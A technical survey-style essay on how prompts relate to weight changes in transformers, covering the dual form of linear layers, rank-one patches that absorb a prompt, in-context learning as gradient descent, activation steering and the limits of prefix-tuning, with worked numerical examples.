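The trained layer gives the same output as its starting weights plus linear attention over everything it saw in training. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) presents this result for layers inside deep networks and credits the mathematics to Aizerman and colleagues, who worked it out in 1964 for the perceptron, an early single-layer network. The paper calls the weight matrix the "primal" form and the list of training inputs and error signals the "dual" form.

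If a layer starts with all its weights at zero and is trained to return (2, 1) for the input (1, 0) and (0, 3) for the input (0, 1), one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 1, gives exactly S, the matrix from the two-token prompt at the start of the section. Irie and Gershman describe a construction that uses this overlap, in which von Oswald and colleagues (2023) chose slow weights by hand so that a linear attention layer, given example inputs and outputs in its context, computes what a gradient step on those examples would. The construction proves that a prompt can have the effect of a training step, but it doesn't show whether language models learn from examples in this way.

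The dual form also applies to the matrices inside attention. The key of "angler" is W_K x, and W_K is a sum over training inputs. Irie and colleagues therefore describe attention as retrieval on two levels, in which linear attention over the training data produces the keys and softmax attention over the context then selects among them.

The identity holds only layer by layer, and the inputs and error signals of a deep layer depend on the weights of all the other layers at that moment in training. It also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so the result is generally no longer an outer product. The list is also impractically long. For an 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix, each training token adds 16,384 numbers, so the list outgrows the matrix after 4,096 tokens. After a trillion tokens, the list for this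 one matrix would take up about 33 petabytes at 16 bits per number.

The list also can't be recovered from the matrix. A prompt with the keys (2, 0) and (1, 3) and the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) would have produced the same S, despite sharing no key or value with the original. Irie and colleagues remark that "nothing is forgotten" in the dual form, since every training input stays in the sum and only retrieval can fail. This is true of the list, but the network runs on the matrix, in which thousands of contributions may have cancelled out.

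### Where the resemblance stops

The softmax is the largest omission from the picture of context as a weight matrix. If the example had a third token with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (5, 0), the query (1, 0) would overlap with this key by 0.6, and linear attention would return (5, 1), far from the stored (2, 1). With a longer query, (10, 0), linear attention would return ten times that output, but softmax attention would return about (2.05, 0.98), close to the stored value, because the first key's score is four higher than the third's and so gets 98% of the weight.

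Linear attention retrieves without error only if the keys are orthogonal, and a d-dimensional space has room for only d such keys. Schlag and colleagues tested this with random key-value pairs and 64-dimensional keys. Linear attention started to make errors at about 60 pairs. Softmax attention did better than every linear version, although it also had difficulty beyond 500 pairs.

A cache also grows with each token, while a matrix keeps its size. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, where keys and values have 128 numbers each, a matrix S for one key-value head would have 16,384 entries, as many numbers as the cache holds for 64 tokens. At the full context length, the cache is 2,048 times as large as the matrix. The extra memory is useful only because of the softmax. Without it, as Irie and Gershman observe, a model with a growing list of keys and values computes nothing that the fixed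 matrix couldn't.

Schlag and colleagues tested how much the growth helps, using models of about 90 million parameters that processed text continuously, without a cut-off. A model with the delta rule reached a perplexity of 29.4 (lower is better). A Transformer-XL, which keeps a stretch of earlier activations to attend to, did worse with the same amount of memory, at 65.5, but better with 48 times as much, at 25.5. Linear attention with the additive rule broke down, with a perplexity over 260. Irie and Gershman report that standard transformers are still far better at retrieving exact details from a context, while delta-rule models can do some things that transformers struggle with, such as tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Some recent architectures contain layers of both types.

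The cache and the weights also differ in what gets written to them. The cache receives a key and a value for every token, however predictable. In the dual form, the value is an error signal, so an example that the model already predicts perfectly adds nothing to the weights. The delta rule brings fast weights closer to this because it writes only the error in what S retrieves, but it measures that error against the value the slow weights have just computed, while training measures it against the actual next token.

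The most persistent asymmetry is that the rule for writing to S is in the slow weights, which the prompt doesn't change. S starts at zero in each run, and whatever enters it has gone through W_K and W_V. Context can fill the matrix and, in the deeper layers, influence what later tokens write there, but it can't change the rule. In principle, a network could change its own rule. Irie and Gershman mention networks, going back to Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s, that merge the slow and fast parts into one network that modifies itself. These can perform a wider range of computations, but they have to process their training sequences one step at a time, which makes them too slow to train at the scale of a large language model.

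## Rewriting a prompt as a change to the weights

In the fast-weight picture, a prompt produces its own matrices and does not change the trained ones. Dherin and colleagues instead treat the prompt as a change to a trained matrix, the first one in the MLP layer. They prove that if you delete the prompt and add the right correction to that matrix, the block's output for the current token stays exactly the same.

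### The correction for one token

Follow one token through one block. Let a_C be the vector that attention passes to the MLP layer when the full context is there, and a the vector it passes after you delete some of the context, either an instruction or everything before the token. Write W for the MLP's first matrix, and ignore the skip connection for now, so that the deleted text can affect the rest of the block only through W. Provided that a isn't zero, the correction is

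$$\Delta = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{|a|^2}$$

The proof takes one line, because aᵀa = |a|²:

$$(W + \Delta)\,a = Wa + W(a_C - a)\,\frac{a^\top a}{|a|^2} = W a_C$$

Everything after W receives the same vector as it did with the full context, so the block's output is the same.

Δ is a rank-one update, the outer product of W(a_C − a) and a, divided by |a|². Other matrices also turn a into W(a_C − a), but Δ has the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Any such matrix must stretch a by a factor of |W(a_C − a)|/|a|. A matrix can't stretch a vector by more than the matrix's Frobenius norm, and the norm of Δ is exactly |W(a_C − a)|/|a|.

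For an example with two-number vectors, take the token "bank" in "The angler sat on the bank", with an instruction in front of the sentence. Suppose that

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix},\qquad a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},\qquad a_C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The instruction has added (0, 1) to the vector, and W turns (0, 1) into (0, 2). The patch, to use Dherin and colleagues' word for the correction, is therefore

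$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the instruction, the layer computes W(1, 1) = (1, 2). Without it, the patched layer computes (W + Δ)(1, 0), which is also (1, 2).

The same patch fails for "sat" if its vector is (0, 1) without the instruction and (1, 1) with it. The layer should again give (1, 2), but the patched matrix gives (0, 2), the same as W without the patch. This happens because, as Dherin and colleagues show, the patch changes nothing for vectors at right angles to a, and (0, 1) is at right angles to (1, 0). For a vector at some other angle, the patch would add a scaled copy of the correction for "bank" rather than the correction for "sat".

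### Gated, normalised and many-layer models

Real blocks have a skip connection, which carries the difference a_C − a around the MLP layer and adds it to the output. Dherin and colleagues add the missing difference to the layer's output bias, a trained vector that many older models have. Gemma and Llama have no such bias. They also normalise vectors before the MLP layer and use a gated MLP, which has two input matrices and multiplies their results entry by entry.

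Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, found corrections for these designs. Each of the two input matrices gets a rank-one patch with the same formula as before, except that normalised vectors take the place of a and a_C. The difference that the skip connection would have carried goes somewhere else. Gemma normalises the MLP's output and multiplies each entry by a trained scale. If h is the output before that scaling, v and v_C are the vectors on the skip connection without and with the context, and ⊘ means division entry by entry, then the scale m has to change by

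$$\Delta m = (v_C - v) \oslash h$$

This requires that no entry of h is zero. In Llama and Falcon, which don't have the final scale, another rank-one patch, to the MLP's output matrix, has the same effect. The paper also covers mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of several MLP layers. It gives one design for which the method fails, a block that normalises the MLP's output and has no trained scale, because the length of that output is limited and it can't make up for an arbitrarily large shift. Goldwaser and colleagues know of no real model built this way.

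For a model with many layers, the procedure patches the blocks in order. The first patch makes the first block's output for the current token match what it would have been with the context. The second block then receives the right input, but it still has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it needs its own patch, as does every later block. To compute the patches, the procedure runs the original model once with the full context and records each block's output. It then runs the model without the context and calculates each block's patch using the actual output of the patched block below, so that later patches correct earlier rounding errors.

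Goldwaser and colleagues tested this on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with five prompts, including a request for a one-sentence Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. At each step they computed new weights that absorbed the prompt and all the text generated so far, then compared the patched model's next token with the original's. Every token matched in 32-bit arithmetic, but only 87.5% matched in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The mismatches occurred because the update divides by h, which has some entries close to zero. A more stable version, which puts most of the change into the MLP's output matrix and leaves only a small remainder for m, raised agreement in bfloat16 to 100%. Falcon-7B, which needs no such division, reached 100% in bfloat16 with the plain update. The method also worked on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with an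 image in the context.

When the two models chose different tokens, the experiment continued with the original model's choice, so the 87.5% measures agreement on identical text and mistakes couldn't build up. The equality is mathematically exact, and these tests mainly check whether it still holds after rounding. Dherin and colleagues had run the same kind of test on a 10-layer transformer trained on regression problems, where the two computations agreed to about one part in a million.

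### A new patch for every token

Goldwaser and colleagues acknowledge that a patch reproduces the prediction for only one token with one particular history. The model needs a new set of patches at every step. If it keeps the old ones while generating freely, the attention values of the new tokens stop its predictions from matching those made with the prompt.

Computing the patch still requires running the model with the context, because the formula contains a_C. Dherin and colleagues describe the patched run as a different computation that is "never performed on the hardware". The weights in the GPU's memory don't change from W to W + Δ.

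Context can act as a weight change, but its scope is narrower than that of an ordinary weight change. The patch that replaces the context applies to only one token, so it is shorter-lived than the context itself.

Linear attention helps to show where the dependence on the token comes from. There the deleted text amounts to one fixed matrix S that multiplies the query q, so a_C − a = Sq, and the patch becomes

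$$\Delta = W S\,\frac{q\,a^\top}{|a|^2}$$

S is the same for every token, but q and a vary. The MLP matrix multiplies a rather than q, so a fixed change to that matrix generally can't reproduce the effect of S. In 2024, Chen and colleagues added new bias terms to linear attention layers to store the context. According to Dherin and colleagues, Chen and colleagues also proved that an exact conversion is impossible in standard architectures without such terms. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues wanted one conversion that works for every query, while Dherin and colleagues allow a different one for each token.

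### Does the theorem tell us anything about learning?

Dherin and colleagues present their result as a possible explanation of in-context learning, and this is where I would expect a sceptic to object.

The proof requires only two vectors, with *a* not zero, and does not involve training or examples. Goldwaser and colleagues' version of the lemma covers any change of input. The numbers for "bank" could have come from a helpful instruction, gibberish or random noise, and the patch would be the same.

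Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas hold for any weights, "including initialization". A transformer with random weights can't learn a task from examples, yet its context also has an exact rank-one patch. The existence of a patch is therefore not evidence of learning, and the objection holds against the theorem alone. Any evidence has to come from what the patches look like in models that do learn.

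In one of two experiments of this kind, Dherin and colleagues took a transformer trained to solve linear regression problems from examples in its context, and computed its patch after each new example. They also fine-tuned the MLP weights on the same examples by ordinary gradient descent. Test error fell similarly in both cases, and the two weight changes pointed in similar directions. This is some evidence, since the result could have come out differently, but the model was trained only on such problems.

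The other experiment replaced attention with a recurrent layer, which reads tokens one at a time into a fixed-size state. With attention, each further example changed the patch less and less. With the recurrent layer, the changes stayed erratic, and Dherin and colleagues take this to explain why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. But if aᵢ is the layer's output after i examples, the formula for the patch gives the size of each change as

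$$|\Delta_{i+1} - \Delta_i| = \frac{|W(a_{i+1} - a_i)|}{|a|}$$

The denominator doesn't depend on the examples, so the measure only tracks how far one more example moves the layer's output, which anyone can measure without mentioning patches. Softmax attention is also an average over tokens, so one more token tends to move it less as the context grows, whether or not the model has learned anything.

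The resemblance to model editing has a similar explanation. The smallest change to a matrix that corrects the output for a single input always has rank one. In 2022, Meng and colleagues changed facts stored in a language model with rank-one updates to its MLP matrices. Dherin and colleagues suggest that such edits use the mechanism by which a model adapts to its context, but the algebra would produce the resemblance even without a shared mechanism.

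### One patch for many tokens

A patch would be more useful if it also worked for tokens that nobody had computed it from. In the example, the patch that "sat" needs has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Adding it to the patch for "bank" gives a matrix that serves both tokens:

$$W + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Simple addition works here because the two vectors are at right angles. More generally, one matrix can work for as many tokens as the vector a has entries, if the tokens' vectors are linearly independent. With more tokens, there is usually no exact solution. For example, if "on" has the vector (1, 1) and the instruction doesn't affect it, its output should be (1, 2), but the combined patch makes it (2, 4).

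The best remaining option is a compromise. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, choose the single matrix M that minimises the total squared error over n sample tokens:

$$M = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} W(a_{C,i} - a_i)\,a_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i a_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

In the example, the patched layer outputs (0.67, 1.33) for "bank" and "sat" and (1.33, 2.67) for "on". All three outputs should be (1, 2), so each is off by a third.

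Mazzawi and colleagues also average the differences a_C − a into a single vector and add it to the layer's output. They compute both corrections layer by layer over batches of examples, with a penalty that keeps the matrix small. These are their results with the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3:

| Task | Accuracy with the prompt | Accuracy with the patch and no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
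| Translating French words | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translating Spanish words | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up an invented dictionary, 8 entries | 100% | 99% |
| Looking up an invented dictionary, 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

The arithmetic patches needed only ten examples because the model can already add and multiply, so the patch only has to indicate which to do. A patch for rewriting toxic sentences also reduced toxicity about as well as the prompt did, from 90.5% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the prompt. But it preserved the meaning less well, with a similarity score of 62.2 compared with 68.1.

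The result on capitals is harder to explain, because there too the facts are already in the model's weights and the prompt only has to specify the task. Mazzawi and colleagues describe the patched model as "highly comparable" to full prompting on translation and general knowledge. That description is fair for translation but not for capitals, where the patched model scores 47.6% and full prompting scores 79.0%.

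The dictionary task is the only one in which the patch has to supply new information. Accuracy falls slowly as the dictionary grows, but it falls a lot when the question's template differs from those used to compute the patch. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this larger drop to overfitting. The patch seems to have captured how the model responds to a certain form of question more than it captured the dictionary entries.

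### In-context learning as gradient descent

A stronger claim is that examples in the context have the same effect as the weight change from training on them. Von Oswald and colleagues chose weights by hand that make this true for linear attention, and Dherin and colleagues give a version of that construction small enough to work through on paper.

Suppose that the context contains two examples of the rule y = 2x, namely (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the question is x = 3. A model that predicts y = ωx and starts from ω = 0 takes one gradient step on the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1:

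$$\omega = 0 - 0.1\,\big[(0 - 2)\cdot 1 + (0 - 4)\cdot 2\big] = 1$$

Its prediction for x = 3 moves from 0 to 3, halfway to the correct answer of 6.

In the attention version, no stored number changes. Each example's value is the pair (x, y), its key is −0.1 times its x, and the query is 3. The question itself contributes (3, 0), so the layer's output is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} - 0.3\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} - 0.6\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

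The next layer has the fixed weights (0, −1), which ignore the 1.5 and turn −3 into 3. This matches the prediction from the gradient step, as it would for any examples and any question. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, further layers take further gradient steps, and a second step would bring the prediction to 4.5. They also trained linear-attention transformers on regression problems and found that the trained models carried out updates much like gradient descent.

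Shen, Mishra and Khashabi disputed in 2023 that this carries over to real language models. They pointed out that the supporting experiments used models trained specifically to learn from examples in context, whereas language models pick up the ability by predicting ordinary text, and that the hand-picked weights don't resemble those of real models. They also noted that a gradient step on a whole set of examples adds up their contributions, so their order makes no difference, but reordering the examples in a prompt often changes a language model's answers. In LLaMA-7B, they found that fine-tuning on examples and placing them in the prompt changed the output probabilities in different ways. They concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

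Earlier work had found that examples in a prompt and fine-tuning on those examples have similar internal effects. In 2024, Deutch and colleagues warned about this evidence because they found comparable similarity in untrained models, which can't learn in context at all.

If a model performed gradient descent on its examples, it should learn wrong answers from random labels. Dherin and colleagues cite Min and colleagues (2022), who found that random labels did little harm, which suggests that the examples mostly helped the model recognise a task it already knew. They also cite later work by Wei and colleagues, who found that larger models start to follow switched labels, so the role of examples may depend on model size.

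The patches might look like new support for the claim, because Dherin and colleagues can write their growth, token by token, as a series of gradient steps. They concede that this form is algebraic. Whatever matrix G you add to W, the addition is a gradient step with learning rate h on the loss

$$L(W) = -\frac{\mathrm{trace}(G^\top W)}{h}$$

since the gradient of L is −G/h. The loss is chosen to fit the step, so any sequence of changes would qualify. Goldwaser and colleagues derive the same form for modern architectures and state that it doesn't imply that a transformer runs this learning algorithm.

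As of 2026, these papers show that a transformer can carry out gradient descent on examples in its context, and that small models trained on regression do something close to it. They don't establish that a language model trained on ordinary text does this, and its sensitivity to the order of examples is a good reason to doubt that it does so in any simple form.

### From weight changes to activations

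Researchers have also worked on the opposite conversion, which reproduces the effect of fine-tuning by changing activations while keeping the weights fixed. This work builds on activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations during a run to shift its behaviour.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare small changes to the two in a gated MLP layer:

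$$\mathrm{GLU}(h) = W_d\,\big(\phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h\big)$$

Here φ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Shifting h by Δh changes the two inner products by W_gΔh and W_uΔh, while fine-tuning changes them by (ΔW_g)h and (ΔW_u)h. For small changes, both kinds of change pass through the rest of the calculation in the same way, except that fine-tuning can also change W_d.

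Converting a weight change into a shift in activations is harder than converting context into weights. A single shift Δh in the layer's input h would have to satisfy both W_gΔh = (ΔW_g)h and W_uΔh = (ΔW_u)h. The two matrices usually have several times as many rows as h has entries, so there are far more equations than unknowns. A shift added after the layer can always match the fine-tuned output, because it can be the difference between that output and the original one, but that difference varies from token to token.

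Adila and colleagues therefore train a small function that computes the shift from the current activations and place it at the end of each block, where it also covers the skip connection. The function's trained parameters number 0.04% of the model's total, and they report accuracy within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average.

They also show that the two methods can do different things. Suppose a block computes x + F(x), where x is a single number and F is ReLU, and the task is to output the absolute value of x, which equals −x + 2F(x). Retraining the weight on F gives x + αF(x), which is −1 at x = −1 whatever α is. Multiplying the block's output by β gives −β at x = −1 and 2β at x = 1, but both should be 1. Using both methods gives β(x + αF(x)), which is the absolute value of x when α = −2 and β = −1. This comparison keeps F fixed, whereas full fine-tuning would change it. In experiments,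 combining the two methods did up to 3.8% better than either alone.

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) start from several LoRA adapters, one for each behaviour, and give each an adjustable strength s_k. They calculate how fast a layer's activations change as each strength rises from zero, average this over many inputs, and use the result as a steering vector. An operator can then combine behaviours by adding their vectors. This approximation has an error whose upper bound grows with the square of the strengths. Averaging adds a further error, because the right shift in activations depends on the prompt.

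A fixed shift can sometimes be enough. In *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes*, Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar (2026) removed the weakest tenth of the components of one MLP matrix in RoBERTa, an older language model. This raised its accuracy at identifying people's professions from their biographies from 64.5% to 71.9%. They then restored the matrix and instead added, at every position, the average change that the removal had made to its output. Accuracy was between 71.8% and 72.0%. They call the added vector a "steering prompt", although it contains no text or tokens. They tested one task on one small model, so the result doesn't show how often a fixed shift is enough.

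A vector that the model adds at every position, whatever the token, is the same thing as a bias. Huang and colleagues have in effect exchanged one weight change for another. *WAQS* (2026) uses this kind of overlap in the other direction, with steering that multiplies the activations by a matrix M and adds a vector b. If the result goes straight into a weight matrix W, then

$$W(Mh + b) = (WM)\,h + Wb$$

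so an operator can store WM and Wb as the new matrix and bias, and steer no more. Unlike a token's patch, this conversion is exact for every h.

### Replacing a prompt token with an edited activation

Editing the vector of an existing token can also imitate a prompt, without changing weights or adding tokens. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) shows that in a single attention head, such an edit can have exactly the same effect as adding a token to the prompt.

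Suppose that, before the softmax divides by the total, the current query gives an existing token a weight of 1 and an added prompt token a weight of 3, and that their values are (2, 0) and (0, 4). Together they contribute (2, 12) to the weighted sum and 4 to the total weight. One token with the value (0.5, 3) and a weight of 4 would contribute the same. Moving the existing token's vector three quarters of the way towards the prompt token's vector gives it the right value. Moving it along a direction that W_V maps to zero can then raise its weight to 4 without changing its value. This works only if such a direction exists and affects the token's score with the current query.

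The weights of 1 and 3 belong to one query, so this match, like the MLP patch, depends on the token being processed. But it is less fragile than the patch, because it still holds when the query changes in any but one or two directions. In those directions, the error grows at most in proportion to how far the query moves. Longer prompts add more of these directions. Zhu and Zhu keep all the other vectors fixed in this analysis, and they don't claim that a set of such edits could replace a prompt throughout a model.

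They tested whether a brief edit can have lasting effects on behaviour by applying known steering vectors only for a short stretch starting at the prompt's last token, across four models and five tasks. Editing even a single token often kept much of the control that steering every token gives, and did less damage to the model's general abilities. It worked even for the format of an answer that came after a long stretch of reasoning. The effect can last because later tokens attend to the edited token, and because the text it influences becomes part of the context.

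## What a prompt cannot do that a weight change can

Each of these conversions is an attempt to find another way to produce behaviour that a prompt or a fine-tune already produces. They leave open whether, for every behaviour that new weights could give a model, some prompt could also produce it. An ideal statistical predictor is a useful starting point because prompts and weight changes can be interchangeable for it.

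### When it doesn't matter how the data arrive

Take a predictor for flips of one coin whose bias, its probability of heads, is unknown. Before it has any data, the predictor treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After h heads and t tails, Bayes' rule gives the probability of heads on the next flip as

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{h+1}{h+t+2}$$

Suppose the training data contains 6 heads and 2 tails, and the context contains one more head. After training, the predicted probability of heads is 7/10, and the context raises it to 8/11. Training on all nine flips or putting all nine in the context would also have given 8/11, because the formula uses only the total numbers of heads and tails.

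A neural network can learn to predict in this way. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that picks a coin at random, flips it many times, trains the network to predict each flip from the ones before, and then repeats this with another coin. The network's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual flip. The Bayesian predictor for that population of coins has the lowest average error, so a network that trains well approaches it. The network's weights then hold the prior (which coins exist and how common they are), and its activations do the updating within each sequence.

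Here, the training data show what the population of coins is like, while the context is evidence about which coin is in use. In the example with nine flips, both were evidence about the same coin.

### Prompting towards one coin and towards two

Suppose the network has learned from coins of every bias, all equally common, and you want it to predict as if the coin had a bias of 0.7. A prefix of 7 heads and 3 tails brings its predicted probability of heads to 8/12, or 0.67. A prefix of 70 heads and 30 tails brings it to 0.696, and later flips barely move it. Genewein and colleagues show that a long enough prompt can bring an ideal predictor as close as you like to any single task that had some probability in pretraining.

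Now suppose that the target is an even mixture of two coins, with biases of 0.1 and 0.9. You don't know which coin you have, so heads has a probability of 1/2 on the first flip. One head makes the second coin much more likely, and the probability of another head becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1^2 + 0.5 \times 0.9^2}{0.5} = 0.82$$

A prefix must have as many heads as tails to get the first prediction, 1/2, right. With k of each, the prediction after one further head is (k+2)/(2k+3). That is 2/3 with no prefix, 3/5 with one head and one tail, and 0.52 with ten of each, so a longer balanced prefix makes it worse. A prefix of seven heads would raise the prediction after another head to 0.9, but the first prediction would be 8/9 instead of 1/2, and the prediction after a tail would be 0.8 instead of 0.18.

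The prefix fails because the network treats all its flips as coming from one coin. With a uniform prior, any set of flips produces a distribution over biases with a single peak, but the mixture needs two. Training on sequences from the two coins avoids this problem because it changes the network's prior.

The result depends on the prior, though. Suppose 99% of the training sequences came from a fair coin and 1% from a coin that always lands tails. After a prompt of seven tails, the probability that the sequence came from the second coin is 56%, so the prediction is a nearly even mixture of the two. Genewein and colleagues use a prior of this kind to show that an unusual prompt can widen the range of tasks a predictor considers, although typical prompts narrow it.

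They also describe a prior that would let a prompt specify any mixture of coins. This prior covers many possible populations of coins, and its sequences come in segments, each generated by a new coin drawn from the population. A prompt made of many segments from the 0.1 and 0.9 coins is then evidence about the population, as training data are. The same method works for the Solomonoff mixture, a theoretical predictor that gives some probability to every computable distribution. A suitable prompt can make it imitate any of these distributions, but the prompt may have to be extremely long, and whether short prompts would be enough is an open problem.

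Genewein and colleagues describe a second limit on prompting, which applies to tasks that require behaviour unlike anything in the pretraining mixture. A coin with a bias of 0.7 wouldn't count as new in this sense just because that exact bias never came up among the random coins in pretraining. They concede that it is hard to say what would count as new for a language model, because nobody can write down its pretraining distribution.

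### Hard prompts, soft prompts and new weights

The argument so far is about an ideal predictor that reads ordinary tokens. Genewein and colleagues tested whether real networks have the same limit, using a transformer with one attention layer and an LSTM, an older, recurrent network. They trained both on sequences of 100 flips from coins with uniformly random biases. They adapted each network to a new target using sequences of 50 flips, then measured its extra error over 200 flips compared with a predictor that knows the coin's bias.

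Each prefix had six positions. For a hard prompt, the experimenters tried all 64 sequences of six flips and kept the best. For a soft prompt, they trained six vectors of 128 numbers each by gradient descent. They also tried two intermediate kinds of prefix and five ways of changing the weights, including LoRA and full fine-tuning.

When the target was a single coin with bias 0.2, soft prompts were the only prefixes that gave optimal predictions. A prefix of six flips isn't enough even for an ideal predictor, because its first prediction can then be 1/8 or 1/4 but not 1/5. Most of the weight changes also did very well.

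The other target was an even mixture of coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. After one head, the right prediction is 0.68, close to the 0.67 that is ideal for the random coins the original network was trained on. The difference grows with more flips. After six heads and four tails, the right prediction is 0.76, compared with 0.58 for random coins. Soft prompts reduced the error, but no prefix reached the optimum, not even a soft prompt of 25 vectors. In the transformer, full fine-tuning and LoRA both reached the optimum.

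The theory doesn't cover soft prompts, because their vectors don't correspond to any flips. Their failure on the mixture is therefore only an experimental finding, and another experiment suggests it may not be general. Genewein and colleagues trained soft prompts for an untrained transformer with random weights. With these prompts, its predictions were close to optimal for both the mixture and random coins, although they got rapidly worse after the 50 flips used in tuning. The same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM.

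The claim that a prompt can only use what pretraining supplied is therefore too strong for soft prompts. Much of what the untrained transformer could do came from the prompt's 768 numbers, which gradient descent had fitted to 256,000 sequences and which held more information than six actual flips could.

### What a prefix does to one attention head

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) make a different argument, based on the architecture and without assumptions about Bayesian prediction. It concerns prefix-tuning, which puts trained vectors in front of the input at every attention layer, but the algebra is the same for ordinary prompt tokens.

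Suppose that a head's current query gives two content tokens, A and B, scores whose exponentials are 1 and 3. The softmax gives A 25% of the attention and B 75%. Now add a prefix vector whose exponentiated score is 4. A gets 12.5%, B gets 37.5% and the prefix gets 50%. B still gets three times as much as A, and would do so with any prefix, because the prefix changes only the total by which the softmax divides. With o for the head's output without the prefix and o_P for its output if it attended to the prefix alone, the new output is

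$$o_{\text{new}}(q) = \big(1-\alpha(q)\big)\,o(q) + \alpha(q)\,o_P(q)$$

where α is the prefix's share of the attention. Chlon and Huang use the same formula for any context that comes before a query. The prefix shrinks the original output and adds a vector to it, which is why people say that it only adds a bias. It's an unusual bias, though, because both α and o_P vary with the query.

A weight change can alter the ratio of attention between A and B. If you reverse the sign of W_Q, the exponentials become 1 and 1/3, and A gets 75% of the attention that goes to the content. New weights can therefore switch the head from reading mostly from B to reading mostly from A, which a prefix to that head can't do. Petrov and colleagues concluded that prompts and prefixes can bring out skills a model already has, but may not be able to teach it tasks that need new attention patterns.

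### Why the argument weakens in deep models

The ratio is fixed for given queries and keys. In the first layer, these come directly from the content tokens. By the second layer, the prefix has added something to the vectors of A and B, so their keys are different and the ratio between their scores can change.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, found changes of this kind in Meta's LLaMA2-7B-Chat. They removed the prefix's share of the attention in the final layer and rescaled the rest. The pattern among the real tokens differed considerably from the original, though they show this for only one text from each of two datasets. They also report that prefix-tuning changes activations much more than LoRA does. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, a model with a 32-vector prefix scored 0.82 and one with LoRA scored 0.998. The activation result is weaker evidence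 about attention, because a bias that varies with the query could change activations without altering the ratios of attention among the real tokens.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless agree that prefix-tuning works poorly in modern models, which they attribute to the prefix and input competing for attention. If every vector had the same attention score, a 32-vector prefix would get half the attention with a 32-token input and 1% with a 3,168-token input. A prefix much longer than the input would take most of the attention, and a much shorter one would get very little. Training can raise the prefix's scores, but each prefix vector then has to produce both a key that attracts attention and a value that supplies useful content.

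Their alternative, PrefixMemory-Tuning, takes the prefix out of the softmax:

$$o_{\text{new}}(q) = o(q) + M^\top \phi(q)$$

Here φ is a fixed function and M is a trained matrix. They compared it with other methods after training on a single example of each class:

| Model and task | Prefix-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, 28 emotion labels | 5.6% | 36.2% | 32.7% | 45.2% |
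| LLaMA2-7B, 14 topics | 61.3% | 90.1% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| LLaMA2-7B, questions about dates | 21.3% | 67.4% | 38.8% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 28 emotion labels | 21.2% | 26.8% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 14 topics | 82.0% | 89.5% | 94.4% | 96.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, questions about dates | 52.0% | 61.4% | 67.4% | 76.6% |

Wang and colleagues' new method did better than prefix-tuning on every task, by 29 percentage points on average. But it in effect replaces the prefix with a weight change, because M is a fixed matrix that multiplies a function of the query. Their finding that it works about as well as other weight changes therefore doesn't contradict Petrov and colleagues. The training sets also had only 6 to 28 examples, so the scores measure how well each method adapts from very little data rather than what it could do with plenty. Full fine-tuning, for example, can produce any weights that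 LoRA can, yet it scored 28.6 points below LoRA on one task.

### Transformers that a prompt can make compute anything

In 2024, Petrov, Torr and Bibi proved a result that seems to contradict their 2023 paper. They showed that a transformer's weights can be set so that, for any continuous function, some prefix makes the transformer approximate it. Qiu and colleagues proved a similar result for computable functions the same year. They showed that a single transformer of finite size can compute any of them, given the right prompt, by writing out the intermediate steps as tokens.

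A prefix can work like a lookup table, which suggests how the first result is possible. Suppose a head's prefix vectors have keys spread evenly over all the directions a query can take, and each vector's value is the output the function should give for that direction. If the scores are large enough, the prefix gets almost all the attention and the query selects the nearest entry. The ratio of attention between content tokens A and B is still fixed, as the 2023 argument requires, but it no longer matters because the output hardly depends on their values. A more accurate approximation needs more entries and so a longer prefix.

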